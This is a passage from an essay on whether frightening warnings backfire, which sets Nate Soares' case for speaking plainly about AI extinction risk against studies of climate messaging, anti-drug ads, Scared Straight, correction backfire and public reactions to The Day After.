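Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urges people who believe that AI could kill everyone to say so openly and often. He wrote the piece before the release of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he had a reason to want people talking about the subject.

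Soares thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if someone talks about extinction as though it were shameful to believe in, others will treat it that way. He also thinks softened warnings sound suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares believes politicians saw the bill as an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors, because a person who thought everyone was about to die would surely ask for more than a report.

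After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped draft it drew the opposite conclusion, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares accepts that the bill's failure fits both views and so can't settle the disagreement.

His main evidence is the response to his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one didn't have time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed replied. The responses show that some influential people will take a blunt warning seriously when it comes with a whole book of arguments. They are weak evidence of how the public would react to a short message, or of whether a gentler book would have done better.

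Soares also recounts a dinner at which his companions cautiously suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years. Campaigners can underestimate their audience, though we can't tell from one case how often they do.

Soares agrees that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash, but he distinguishes it from stating a view plainly. The research on reactance supports this distinction. A speaker can say "I think AI could kill everyone" without adding that only a fool would disagree.

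Another argument for plain speech doesn't depend on whether it works. If a campaigner wants a treaty because they fear extinction but talks only about jobs, listeners can't judge the real reason. They may support the treaty for a reason the campaigner considers minor, and may feel tricked if they find out. Critics have accused Soares of using honesty to avoid a hard choice between telling the truth and being effective. He replies that honesty is also the effective strategy, but someone could reject that claim and still think campaigners owe the public their real reasons.

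The argument from honesty allows campaigners who worry about both unemployment and extinction to mention both. It also limits plain speakers, since one who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would mislead people by announcing that everyone will die. Trippenbach and colleagues gave each of their messages a single theme, so their results don't show how people would respond to a speaker who started with jobs and then explained that the same technology might kill them.

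## How often messages truly backfire

Researchers who look for backfire effects in large randomized experiments seldom find them. The best evidence that they happen comes from a small experiment on climate news, a billion-dollar anti-drug campaign, and trials in which teenagers visited prisons. In each case, some of the audience seems to have changed in the opposite direction from the one intended, compared with people who received less of the message or none. It is much less clear whether fear was responsible.

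### A climate story about farmers

Hart and Nisbet (2011) recruited 240 adults at a mall in rural upstate New York for *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*. A third read nothing. The rest read an invented news story warning that climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus to people who work outdoors. The story named and pictured eight farmers at risk, who lived in upstate New York in the version given to half of the readers and in Georgia or France in the versions given to the other half. All 240 adults then rated their support for government action on climate change on a scale from 3 to 21.

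On average, neither story changed support. But compared with members of the same party who read nothing, Democrats who read about the distant farmers supported action more, and Republicans supported it less. The published coefficients imply a drop of roughly 1.7 points (d = −0.4) for someone one standard deviation more Republican than average, and a similar gain for someone equally far toward the Democrats. The story about local farmers produced a weaker version of this pattern, which could have been due to chance.

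Hart and Nisbet attribute the backfire to motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to support your existing views. Republicans identified less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, and people who identified less with the farmers supported action less. Fear probably didn't cause the backfire. Hart and Nisbet didn't measure it, but the story that backfired was probably the less frightening one, since it described a danger to people hundreds or thousands of miles away.

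The experiment was also small. If party loyalty roughly followed a bell curve, only about 25 people in each group leaned Republican. The analysis used everyone's answers to estimate how the effect changed with party, which helps only if the effect changed steadily across the scale.

In *Boomerangs versus Javelins*, Jack Zhou of Duke University also reported widespread boomerang effects after giving Republicans various arguments for government action or personal involvement on climate change. In a commentary, Zhou (2016) added that the effects were two to three times as large among the third of Republicans most interested in politics. Other experiments on climate and party have found resistance without a reversal. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports that party identity could limit the effect of a message about scientific consensus on well-informed Republicans. Reversals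 may be most likely when people hear a case that their own party has already rejected, but even then they don't appear reliably.

### The campaign against marijuana

Congress appropriated more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). The campaign aimed television, radio and print advertisements at people aged 9 to 18 and their parents. The research company Westat interviewed national samples of young people up to four times between 1999 and 2004, and compared those who had seen more of the advertisements with those who had seen fewer.

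*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, Westat's final report (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006), found little sign that the campaign helped. About 77 percent of young people recalled seeing or hearing at least one message a week. Among those who had never used marijuana, those with more exposure later held weaker anti-drug norms. Exposure had no significant overall effect on whether they started using it. GAO notes that higher exposure was associated with more young people starting in one round of interviews, and over the whole campaign in certain subgroups, including girls and children aged 12½ to 13.

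Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the evaluators' suggestion that the advertisements may have made marijuana seem popular. A 13-year-old who keeps hearing the government tell children not to smoke marijuana might reasonably conclude that many do. This could happen without fear, and the bad consequences of drugs were only one of the campaign's themes, alongside how to refuse drugs and better ways to spend time. Those consequences became the main theme in 2002, however, and Orwin and colleagues think exposure during that period may have led more young people to start using marijuana. This is the best evidence that fear contributed, but it is weak.

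Nobody could randomly assign teenagers to see the advertisements, and Westat had no interviews from before the campaign began. To compensate, it compared young people who had been about equally likely to see the advertisements. But teenagers already curious about marijuana might pay more attention to advertisements about it, so their existing curiosity could look like a harmful effect of the advertisements. The White House drug office, which ran the campaign, called the study ill suited to measuring its impact, but GAO judged the findings credible.

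Scheier (2011), however, reported that the campaign had positive effects. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a review, describes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which those who liked the advertisements later used less cannabis. The link held only among existing users, and liking an anti-drug advertisement may just be a sign of wanting to quit. It is fairly safe to conclude that the campaign failed to keep young people off marijuana, but the evidence that it led them to start is much weaker.

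### Teenagers in prison

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten delinquent teenagers out of crime. The teenagers visited the prison, where inmates confronted them with stories of life inside, often including exaggerated ones of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary about the program, "Scared Straight", reported that 16 of 17 participants had stayed out of trouble for three months. There was no comparison group, but more than 30 other places copied the program.

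Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials of prison visits for young people, run from 1967 to 1992 with 946 participants. Eight trials assigned participants at random to visit a prison or get no program, and one did so by alternating names on a list. Seven trials reported how many people in each group reoffended. Their pooled odds ratio was 1.72 (with an interval from 1.13 to 2.62), so the visits seem to have increased crime. If 30 percent of the teenagers who didn't visit a prison reoffended, about 42 percent of those who did would. By the formula that Tannenbaum and colleagues used for fear appeals, the odds ratio converts to a d of about 0.30 in the harmful direction, which is about the size of the average fear appeal's benefit.

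These trials are the strongest evidence of a true boomerang effect, because the comparison groups got nothing and the results came from official records. Their biggest weakness is the New Jersey trial, in which three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers didn't assign them properly. In that trial, 41 percent of the visitors and 11 percent of the comparison group offended again. Without it, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, which is still statistically significant.

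The inmates' threats may not have caused the harm. Petrosino and colleagues at first suspected that the harshest presentations did the most damage, but one of the worst results came from a 1967 Michigan trial in which boys toured a reformatory and heard no presentation. Of those boys, 43 percent offended again, compared with 17 percent of the boys who stayed home. None of the trials collected the data needed to explain the harm. A prison visit also puts delinquent teenagers together in groups of 15 or 20 and introduces some of them to adult criminals, and either could lead to more crime even if nobody was scared.

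### Facts that people don't want to hear

The popular idea of a "backfire effect" comes from research on correcting false beliefs. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a false claim, such as one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Some of the articles also corrected the claim. In a few cases, people whose politics favored the claim believed it more after reading the correction. The Graph Paper Diaries blog post *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* notes that the original sample was about 130 college students, only a quarter of them conservative.

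Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 36 political topics with 8,100 people and found a backfire on one topic. They later extended the work to 52 topics and 10,100 people, with similar results. In an interview with Poynter (2016), they said that people of all political views generally moved toward the facts, most readily when a correction contradicted the other side. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find the effect.

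At least one backfire effect appeared again in a second study. Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines could make people already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect a year later with the flu vaccine.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, went looking for reversals where theory said they should occur, among people who already disagreed with the message. They ran three experiments. (The participant counts below include small corrections from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which left the conclusions unchanged.)

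| Topic | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Graphs for or against it, or nothing |
| Minimum wage | 1,169 | Two videos for raising it, two against, one of each, or two unrelated to the debate |
| Death penalty | 686 | Two reports claiming that it reduces crime, increases crime or has no clear effect, in various combinations |

Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The gun control experiment is the most impressive because they ran it about ten days after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, when feelings were high. Evidence for gun control barely changed opponents' views, and evidence against it made supporters about 7 percentage points less likely to want stricter laws, when a backlash would have made them more likely to.

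The other two experiments fit the definition of a boomerang effect slightly less well, because their main estimates used a baseline of people who saw arguments from both sides. Against that baseline, two videos favoring a higher minimum wage moved opponents of an increase 0.77 points toward supporting one, on a seven-point scale. Compared with opponents who saw the unrelated videos, the shift was about 0.43 points, still in the intended direction.

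These studies show that people resist unwelcome facts less than is commonly believed. They are weaker evidence about fear, because a graph of gun deaths doesn't tell readers that they and their children may be about to die. Guess and Coppock also suspect that evidence might still push people's views further apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other.

### How an average can hide harm

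An average can be positive even if a message harms a large minority. Suppose a warning about AI moves 80 percent of its audience by 0.35 standard deviations in the intended direction and the other 20 percent by 0.20 in the opposite direction:

(0.8 × 0.35) + (0.2 × −0.20) = 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24

An experimenter who looked only at the average effect would report a success, with an effect not far below the average for fear appeals. That might be right if the campaign only needs a majority. But the warning could do more harm than good if the 20 percent includes most of the engineers who build AI systems, or the senators whose votes a treaty needs.

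Researchers can't observe both how a person reacts to a message and how the same person would have felt without it, so they have to look for backfire indirectly. They can check whether the message spreads opinions further apart, as it might if it persuaded some people and pushed others the opposite way. In the gun control experiment, the spread didn't change. In the minimum wage experiment, it grew in one group, but that could also happen if everyone moved in the intended direction by different amounts.

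This check is very weak. If people's starting views don't predict how they react, the warning above would increase the standard deviation by only about 2 percent. Researchers would need around 14,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting that increase, so they usually have to guess who might react badly and test those people separately.

### Why small studies mislead in both directions

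Researchers usually want an experiment to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With two equal groups and the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect (d), in either direction | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 |
| 0.29 | 190 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |

To detect the −0.20 effect on a fifth of the audience, a researcher needs 390 people from that fifth in each group. A general sample must have about 1,950 people per group, or 3,900 in all, to include that many. Hart and Nisbet had 80 per group. Most fear appeal experiments are also far too small to detect a reversal of this kind, so the rarity of reported reversals is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

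The prison trials show how easily small studies miss harm. Only two of the seven found a significant increase in crime on their own. The other five appeared to show a lack of benefit rather than harm, and the pattern became clear only when reviewers combined the trials.

Small studies can also invent harm. Suppose a message affects nobody, and researchers test its effect in 20 separate subgroups. Each test has a 2.5 percent chance of showing significant harm by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is:

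1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

In a California trial of prison visits, the evaluator ran more than 100 subgroup analyses on 108 boys, and reported that the program may have harmed those at higher risk. That could be true, but we would expect two or three results like it by chance. The anti-drug campaign's apparent effect on girls and on children of 12½ to 13 deserves similar caution. Hart and Nisbet's result is more convincing in this respect because theory predicted a reversal in one particular group. Guess and Coppock registered their plans for two of their experiments before collecting data, so readers can check that they didn't choose the groups afterwards.

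Publication bias, the preference for striking results that may have inflated the early studies of death reminders, makes this worse. With 25 people per group, an effect must be at least about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant boomerang effect in a study that small will look large. Guess and Coppock suggest that reversals also make better papers because one clear reversal proves that backlash can happen, while a null result can't prove that it never does.

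The prison trials may be an example. Five of the nine that Petrosino and colleagues found appeared only in government documents or dissertations. They pooled seven trials, including all five of these. On their own, these five give a pooled odds ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.0, while the two from a journal and a book give about 2.9. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. But someone who read only the published reports of reoffending rates would think the visits were much more harmful than the full set suggests.

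Harmful results can also disappear because they embarrass the people who run a program. The Michigan report hardly discussed its own finding that the boys who toured the reformatory did far worse. After the bad results in California, officials stopped the evaluation and kept the program.

### What people say, what they do and how long it takes

A questionnaire can miss a boomerang effect in behavior. In the California trial, the boys who visited the prison scored better than those who didn't on all eight measures of attitude, including attitudes toward crime and the police. Over the following year, 81 percent of them were arrested, compared with 67 percent of the boys who didn't go. The trial was too small for that difference to be significant, but the boys' better attitudes didn't carry over into their behavior.

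Measuring only people's intentions can also make a message seem to backfire when it has not detectably changed their behavior. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, studied "Think. Don't Smoke", an anti-smoking campaign funded by the tobacco industry. Young people who remembered it were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but not detectably more likely to start smoking.

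Most experiments also show people one message and question them minutes later, while a real campaign repeats its messages for years. Guess and Coppock checked again only ten days later and found that the effects of their videos and reports had shrunk somewhat but hadn't disappeared. If advertisements against marijuana make it seem common, one advertisement may do nothing while hundreds slowly change a teenager's idea of what other teenagers do. A survey experiment would miss that, as well as people who protect themselves by changing the channel, since experimenters usually pay participants to keep watching.

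Long campaigns don't generally backfire either. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people for more than two years and found that exposure to a federal anti-smoking campaign was associated with lower odds of starting to smoke. Davis and colleagues found the same for the "truth" campaign. But *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* reports no detectable effect of "truth" and state advertisements on 18-year-olds one to two years later. None of the three studies randomly assigned people to see the advertisements, a weakness they share with the anti-drug evaluation.

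### What would show that fear backfires

A convincing test of an extinction warning would randomly assign people to get a frightening warning, a calm version with the same facts and the same request, or no warning. If the frightening version did worse than both the calm version and no warning, fear would be a plausible reason. If both versions did equally badly, the problem would more likely be the subject, the speaker or the request. Researchers would also have to measure fear to check that the frightening version frightened people more.

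Researchers would need to name the group they expect to react badly and publish their plan before collecting data. To detect a reversal of −0.20 in a fifth of the public, they would need about 5,900 people across the three experimental groups, or about 1,200 if they recruited only from that fifth. Either sample would be affordable for an online experiment.

Measuring what people do is harder. The researchers could record whether people sign a real petition or contact a representative, and follow them for months while tracking who drops out. One prison trial in Virginia lost 55 percent of its participants within a year. To test a long campaign rather than a single message, they could randomly choose which towns receive it and compare whole towns. An independent team would then have to find the same result in the same group, a test that the original factual backfire effect failed.

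## What nuclear war films and warnings did to the public in the 1980s

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) puts the audience at more than 100 million people, over 40 percent of the country. Dozens of research teams studied the film's effects. Nobody assigned people at random to watch it, so these studies are weaker than a good experiment, but no experiment can show how a whole country responds to the same vivid warning on the same night. The film frightened many viewers, and Americans thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, but their views on what to do about it hardly changed.

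### What people expected the film to do

*The Day After* follows families in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into a nuclear war. Several of the main characters survive the explosions and then die of radiation sickness. In the last scene a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his home. No character argues for or against nuclear weapons. The film presents a threat but doesn't tell viewers what to do about it, so it has only one of the two parts of a fear appeal.

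People on both sides of the nuclear debate still expected the film to change minds (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement to stop adding to nuclear arsenals, organized viewing parties, and one boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared its influence. The publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and the White House communications director worried that the film would leave people feeling hopeless.

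Doctors and teachers prepared for the public to be upset. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) recall in *War of the Worlds Revisited* that the American Psychiatric Association and two other medical associations warned of psychiatric side effects, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff. Education Week (1983) reported that one group was sending teachers questions for the next day's class, such as "How did it make you feel?"

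The expected panic did not happen. The hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, according to Overpeck. Some people left the room during the attack scenes, and some children were upset, but others asked, "When is it supposed to be scary?" Thousands of viewers telephoned the White House, ABC or other organizations, but even 10,000 calls would be only one for every 10,000 viewers.

### How frightened viewers were

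Daniel and colleagues measured the moods of 37 people immediately before and after they watched the film. Nineteen saw it at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. The group's average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 40.9 to 54.7, and depression and hostility also rose.

Three days later, 19 of the viewers filled in the questionnaires again. Their average anxiety had risen from 43.8 before the film to 55.5 after it, then fallen to 42.2. The other 18 didn't return the final questionnaires. If they were the most upset, these figures overstate how quickly the whole group recovered. The viewers were also volunteers, and 13 of them already belonged to groups that tried to raise awareness of nuclear war.

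Daniel and colleagues compared their results with an older study of a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. That film had raised men's anxiety by 14 points, while *The Day After* raised it by 11. The second figure comes from only 13 men, so the difference means little, but it is striking that a film about nuclear war wasn't clearly more frightening than one about workshop accidents. The researchers offer two explanations. Viewers may have defended themselves against the thought of nuclear war, which would be a form of fear control, or a workshop accident may have seemed more likely to happen to them. The first explanation would be bad news for anyone warning of extinction, while the second would only mean that they need to explain why the danger is real.

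Other research suggests the distress lasted longer than three days. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, Fiske (1986) cites a survey in which the emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks.

### Views on nuclear weapons barely moved

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After*, on the evening it was broadcast. Views of nuclear war and military spending on weapons did not change in any important way. The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons.

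Other studies had similar results. Fiske cites 14 sources for the conclusion that the film had no measurable effect on which nuclear policies people preferred. Two are news stories and many of the rest are unpublished papers, but the studies used national, local and classroom samples and questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast. At least one of them would have detected an effect large enough to transform the politics of nuclear weapons.

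Polls taken before and after the film could easily have missed a small effect. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined it. If the film had won over one in five of the rest, support would have risen to about 82 percent. A poll of 500 people before the film and 500 after it would miss a rise of that size more than half the time.

Many of the local surveys were smaller than that. Miller and Quarles (1984) studied how prominent nuclear issues seemed to people, interviewing 92 adults in Knoxville before the broadcast and 232 after it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.14 for fear appeals in the general population, and a survey with samples this small would detect such an effect only about one time in five.

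Another, simpler reason to expect no change in viewers' opinions is that the film contained no call for one. Someone who learned from it that nuclear war would be horrible could conclude that the United States needed fewer missiles, or that it needed more to deter an attack. One married couple interviewed by a television news program supported deterrence and dismissed the film as propaganda. A couple who supported the freeze thought it would wake people up. Fiske argues that drawing attention to an issue strengthens whatever views people already hold. If she is right, the average could stay the same while opinions moved in both directions, though people already at either extreme had little room to move further.

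The Reagan administration quickly supplied the missing recommendation. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the film and said American policy had long been based on the idea that nuclear war was unacceptable. Two days later Reagan said the horror of nuclear war was "why we're doing what we're doing". Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, describes how the administration worked with conservative groups to use the film to support deterrence and arms control talks, and judges that the effort succeeded.

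*The Day After* may even have increased support for Reagan. Crossen and colleagues found that people rallied around him after the film, and Overpeck mentions a poll reported in *Time* in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching. If the film was meant to weaken Reagan, this is the closest result to a boomerang effect in the research on it. ABC insisted that the film was apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was paying "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar".

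I wouldn't put much weight on the rally toward Reagan. Fiske, who drew on an earlier version of the same telephone surveys, reports no change in how much people trusted their leaders to handle war and peace. People who became more favorable to Reagan may have been responding to Shultz rather than to the film. Still, if a campaigner frightens the public without proposing a remedy, an opponent may propose one instead.

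### Less confidence, more intention to act

Opinion polls mostly asked about government policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, also asked how people thought about nuclear war and what they intended to do about it. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

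Viewers' desire to survive a nuclear war fell after the film showed them what life afterward might be like. This is better evidence that they understood the film than that it harmed them.

The other two results are harder to reconcile. Witte's model predicts that people who feel more threatened and less able to do anything will turn to fear control. As predicted, these people reported more passive feelings about nuclear war, but they also intended to do more about it. Perhaps they thought their own efforts were worth making even though they would probably fail. Or perhaps it is easy for people to say they intend to act when an interviewer has just reminded them of nuclear war.

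Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted the opposite result. Reasoning much as Witte later would, he expected a frightening film with no clear way to remove the danger to make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war. He tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and surveyed 316 students who hadn't seen the film. His main finding was that viewers' attitudes toward nuclear weapons became more negative after the film, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare.

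Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the horrible pictures that viewers saw. If so, the film prevented a change that the publicity alone would have caused. But the students chose whether to watch, and Steyaert acknowledges that most similar studies did not find this pattern.

People chose whether to watch, which is a problem for nearly all of this research. A University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch the film, but it found no effect of watching the film itself. A researcher who interviewed people only afterwards might therefore conclude that the film made viewers feel more in control, when they already had felt that way before watching.

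It also describes an experiment that compared messages meant to frighten people, inform them or increase their sense of efficacy. The frightening message made women more active on the nuclear arms issue and men less active. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which samples with more women tended to respond more strongly. The frightening message may have boomeranged among men, but the experiment compared it with other messages rather than with no message.

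### Did the film make people feel powerless?

Fiske concluded that *The Day After* had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, while Schofield and Pavelchak found a decrease. Fiske knew of their research, since she cites a 1984 version of it in her review and thanks both of them for comments on a draft.

One possible explanation is that she was describing the effect of the film, while they were describing the effect of everything that happened around it. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same effects in people who had watched the film and people who hadn't. If efficacy fell equally in both groups, comparing viewers with non-viewers would show no effect of the film, even if the whole country had become less hopeful.

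The same-night telephone surveys may also have started too late to detect a fall in personal political efficacy. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984), an earlier report of those surveys, lists efficacy among the attitudes measured. But the first measurement was on the evening of the broadcast, after weeks of articles about how devastating the film would be. If that coverage had already made people feel powerless, the surveys could find no change between the early and late evening. A baseline from two weeks earlier had a better chance of detecting the fall.

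A longer gap also leaves more time for other events to have an effect. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Anyone who followed the news had good reason to feel less able to prevent a war, whether or not they had seen the film. The loss of confidence may well have been real, but nobody can say how much of it the film caused.

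### A few weeks of attention

The most consistent effect of *The Day After* was that people thought about nuclear war more often. Fewer said they put the threat out of their minds. The change faded within several weeks and also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that people also spent more time thinking about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or talked about it with others. A team led by Stuart Oskamp concluded that the general fuss around the film, rather than the film itself, had drawn people's attention.

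Some beliefs about the subjects that the film had dramatized also changed. After the film, people were more pessimistic about whether survivors would have shelter, food and medical care, and whether anyone could rebuild the country. Less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more. Young people and those with little political experience were especially likely to say that they had learned a lot.

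According to Fiske, the few people who acted mostly sought information, by calling a toll-free antinuclear number or contacting groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility. A campaign ready to recruit them could have benefited. The surveys can't show how many callers later became active, and most people who thought about the film for three weeks never called.

A film about real victims rather than fictional ones seems to have had a very similar effect 13 years earlier. In 1970 Donald Granberg and Norma Faye studied how viewers responded to *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which is about the atomic bombings of the two Japanese cities. The film made them more anxious and reduced their desire to survive a nuclear war, but it didn't change which nuclear policies they preferred.

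In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) examines surveys from the period and finds that fear of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared. The film may have slowed that decline, but it didn't start the antinuclear movement that hoped to benefit from it, since hundreds of thousands of people had already marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

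### What people believed and what they did

Fiske opens her review by describing a friend who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend didn't think about it much, believed she couldn't change the odds, and went on with her life. Fiske thought most Americans were treating nuclear war the same way.

People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three on average, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans thought their own chance of surviving such a war was poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

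Yet people said they seldom worried about nuclear war. When researchers asked them to picture one, they described ruined buildings and barren land more than injured people, and spoke mostly in general terms, such as "utter destruction". They overwhelmingly supported a mutual freeze, but most did not write to their representatives, join or give money to an organization, or sign a petition.

Two small groups behaved differently. Antinuclear activists tried to prevent a war, while survivalists built shelters and stored food so that they could live through one. Their beliefs differed from those of most people in ways that make sense of what they did:

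| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Could I survive it? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | No | Support a freeze, do nothing more |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Write letters, donate, join groups |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Build shelters, store supplies |

Activists thought about nuclear war often, typically for several minutes a day, and had more concrete images of it, such as people screaming or buildings on fire. They also had more political efficacy, including a belief that they personally could take part. Family, friends and people they admired tended to support their activism. Their opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's.

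Survivalists expected a war but reported little worry about it. They had low political efficacy and believed they had little control over their lives in general, even though they were digging their own shelters. Their example matters because a message that raises people's efficacy can make them feel more able to survive a war without making them feel more able to prevent one. A family that learns how to stock a basement may feel much safer and have less reason to demand a treaty.

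These are correlations, and activism may have caused some of the beliefs. A person who joins a group, makes friends there and sees a local council pass a resolution will probably come to believe that citizens can have influence. They will also think about nuclear war more often because they go to meetings about it.

The psychologists Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan examined the question more directly using Rogers's protection motivation theory. As the theory predicts, people intended to do more against nuclear war if they thought it would be both severe and likely. They also intended to do more if they felt capable of political action and believed that it worked. Nearly everyone already agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible, so campaigners in the 1980s probably had more to gain from strengthening the other three beliefs. The study measured intentions rather than actions,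 however, and many people also intended to act after *The Day After*.

Worry by itself didn't seem to make people passive. Powell describes a 1986 analysis in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman used surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 to separate nuclear concern, which meant worrying often about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, which meant thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't survive. Concern and despair were unrelated. Students with more concern were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while students with more despair were less so. The despairing students also felt more worthless and more alienated from their communities, so their despair about the bomb may have been part of a wider unhappiness.

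### Numbness or ordinary inattention?

Psychic numbing, Lifton's term for the suppression of a fear too great to bear, is one explanation for why people who expected to die in a nuclear war did so little. Many psychiatrists and psychologists in the 1980s agreed with him, and some had patients who described vivid nightmares of nuclear war.

Fiske thought there was probably a more ordinary explanation for people's inaction. Most people pay little attention to politics and do nothing about most issues beyond voting, if they vote. They had no reason to treat nuclear weapons differently, because they didn't believe anything they did would matter. She also warned that researchers who cared deeply about nuclear war might be assuming that everyone else cared as much and must be hiding it. The patients with nightmares weren't typical, because they had sought out therapists, and some had chosen therapists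 known as peace activists.

The surveys fit her account better. When the film showed people nuclear war, they reported fear, sadness and worry, as we would expect if they had simply not been thinking about it. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe, 1990) surveyed 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden about their nuclear attitudes and found no evidence of denial in any of the three groups.

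That doesn't rule out numbing. A person who has buried a fear can't report it on a questionnaire. Before *The Day After*, some people had also told interviewers that they put the threat out of their minds, which is a mild version of what Lifton described. A better test would compare nuclear war with an equally remote political problem that frightens nobody. If people ignored both to the same degree, fear would not explain their inattention. If they avoided news about nuclear war more, that would support Lifton.

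Fiske went further and argued that inaction wasn't irrational if people were right that their efforts would have no consequences. A calculation shows how much depends on "no". Suppose a letter to a senator reduces the chance of nuclear war by one in a hundred million, and that the war would kill everyone in the United States, then about 230 million people:

230,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 2.3

The letter barely reduces the writer's own risk of death, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to send it. But on average it saves 2.3 lives for the price of a stamp. Both numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a letter has even that much influence, or whether the freeze would have made war less likely. Still, a campaigner can honestly tell people that a tiny chance of affecting an enormous outcome may be worth an hour of their time. Few nuclear campaigners seem to have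 made this argument.

### Nuclear warnings that offered a remedy

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned the readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, about nuclear winter. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block most sunlight and lower temperatures to about −25°C, killing crops and farm animals and perhaps threatening the human species. Neither sheltering at home nor fleeing to New Zealand would offer an escape.

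Sagan anticipated fear control. He told readers that psychiatrists called the wish not to think about such things "denial", and asked them to keep reading. A box in the article, headed "SOMETHING YOU CAN DO", suggested writing one letter to Reagan and another to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters.

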